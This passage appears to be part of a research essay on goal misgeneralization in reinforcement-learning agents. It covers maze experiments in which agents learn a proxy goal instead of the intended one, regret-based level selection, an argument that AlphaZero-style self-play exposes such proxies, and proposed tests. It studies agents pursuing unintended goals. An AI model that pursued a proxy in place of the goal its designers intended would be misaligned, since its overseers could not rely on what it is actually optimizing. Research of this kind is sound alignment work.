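The researchers also trained the agents for longer. In the cheese on a dish environment, when 0.1 percent of levels were distinguishing, agents trained on randomly sampled levels gradually learned the intended goal after more than 200 million steps. At lower shares, they still did worse after 1.5 billion steps than most of the regret-based agents did after 200 million. Longer training can partly make up for the rarity of distinguishing levels, because the agent meets more of them in total, but it is inefficient.

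None of the methods can use situations that never come up in training. When the original training distribution contained no distinguishing levels, ACCEL succeeded if its edits could move the cheese away from the corner and failed like the other methods if they could not.

Network design affects how large the share has to be. The network in the main dish experiment received the dish's position six times and the cheese's position once, which made the dish easier to learn from. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues gave it each position only once, random sampling was fairly reliable even at small shares. Some agents went to the cheese in most parts of a maze but missed it in a few places, so an agent can have the intended goal in most situations and lack it in others.

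The evidence therefore favors a narrower version of the breadth view. Varying the layout can make an agent competent on new layouts, as MuZero's Procgen scores show. To give it the intended goal, training must also vary the features that distinguish that goal from its proxies, often enough and with enough reward at stake. For example, training on ten thousand new mazes with the cheese always in the corner makes an agent better at reaching the corner. Goal misgeneralization requires competence on new levels, because an agent that fails whenever the walls move can't competently pursue anything.

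### Self-play as a source of hard cases

In these experiments, a program decided how often the coin or the cheese moved. In self-play, an opponent helps choose the positions, which suggests why AlphaZero might have learned to pursue winning instead of a proxy. None of the experiments above trained agents by self-play, so they do not test the argument that follows.

Suppose an early version of AlphaZero overrates material. This does no harm in most positions, because the side with more material usually wins. Now and then, the search or the random choice of moves in training leads one side to give up its queen and deliver checkmate. That side scores +1 and the side that took the queen scores −1, so the network learns to rate the sacrifice more highly. Because both sides use the same network, both become more likely to play for such positions. Now suppose an agent that hoards material averages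 a draw in ordinary games and loses whenever a sacrifice decides the game. If sacrifices decide 2 games in 100, its average result is −0.02. If its opponents learn to steer half of their games that way, its average falls to −0.5.

A maze generator would have kept the share at 2 percent, but an opponent has a reason to raise it, because the opponent can win positions in which the proxy fails. The share should stay high while the weakness lasts and fall once the agent corrects it. Self-play would then work somewhat like regret-based training, without anyone having to identify the proxy or calculate the regret.

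One of the experiments seems to count against this. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried a trainer that picked the levels with the lowest score instead of the highest regret. It filled its store with levels that no agent could solve, and the agents learned almost nothing. In most runs, the cheese was walled off in about 80 percent of the stored levels, compared with 18 percent of ordinary levels. A chess opponent also tries to minimize the agent's result, so one might expect it to teach just as badly.

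But an opponent in chess can't make a good result impossible from the start, as walling off the cheese does in a maze. Every game begins from the same position, which is probably a draw with perfect play. If perfect play guarantees a result of *v* from the start and the agent gets *V*, its shortfall is *v* − *V*. Since *v* is the same in every game, an opponent that minimizes *V* also maximizes the shortfall. In the mazes, the best possible score differed from level to level, so a low score could mean either a poor agent or an impossible level. A chess opponent can reach a position that is lost for the agent, but only after the agent has made a mistake.

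A more serious weakness of the argument is that the opponent in self-play has the same network. If both sides overrate material, neither may find the sacrifice that would punish the error. The argument therefore predicts correction only for proxies that a near-copy of the agent can find a way to exploit. Ordinary self-play did leave gaps of other kinds, and training from puzzle positions repaired some of them.

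The 30 agents in FTW's population had different networks and reward weights, which made shared errors less likely. But the agents could not choose the maps, and because each game used a new maze, they had little time to exploit a rival's usual routes. The testers were able to do this on a fixed map. In Atari, MuZero had no opponent, so nothing steered it toward situations in which a proxy for the score would fail.

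An agent's own behavior can sometimes produce the correction without an opponent. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to chop trees that grow back faster when more of them are standing. While it was learning, chopping faster always earned more reward, and it eventually cut down nearly everything. Its reward then stayed close to zero for a long time before it learned to leave some trees standing. By becoming good at chopping, the agent had created situations where chopping as fast as possible no longer got the most wood over time. When the trees could not grow back after the last one was gone, the agent still cut them all down and could not recover.

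Researchers could test the self-play argument in chess by saving the network at many points in training and counting how often its games reach positions where the winning move gives up material. A strong engine that took no part in the training would have to do the counting. If the argument is right, these positions should become more common while the network overrates material and less common after its value estimates have improved. If their frequency stays flat, or the estimates improve before it rises, something else corrected the estimates.

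Researchers could make a cleaner comparison with a small game in which a proxy fails in a known share of positions, as in the maze experiments. They would train one group of agents by self-play and another against a fixed opponent that never steers toward those positions, with the same reward, network and number of games. They would then test both groups on distinguishing positions that neither had met. If the self-play agents pursued the win and the others pursued the proxy, the opponent's steering would be the likely cause. The experiment should also include a proxy that is hard for a copy of the agent to exploit, because self-play ought to fail there.
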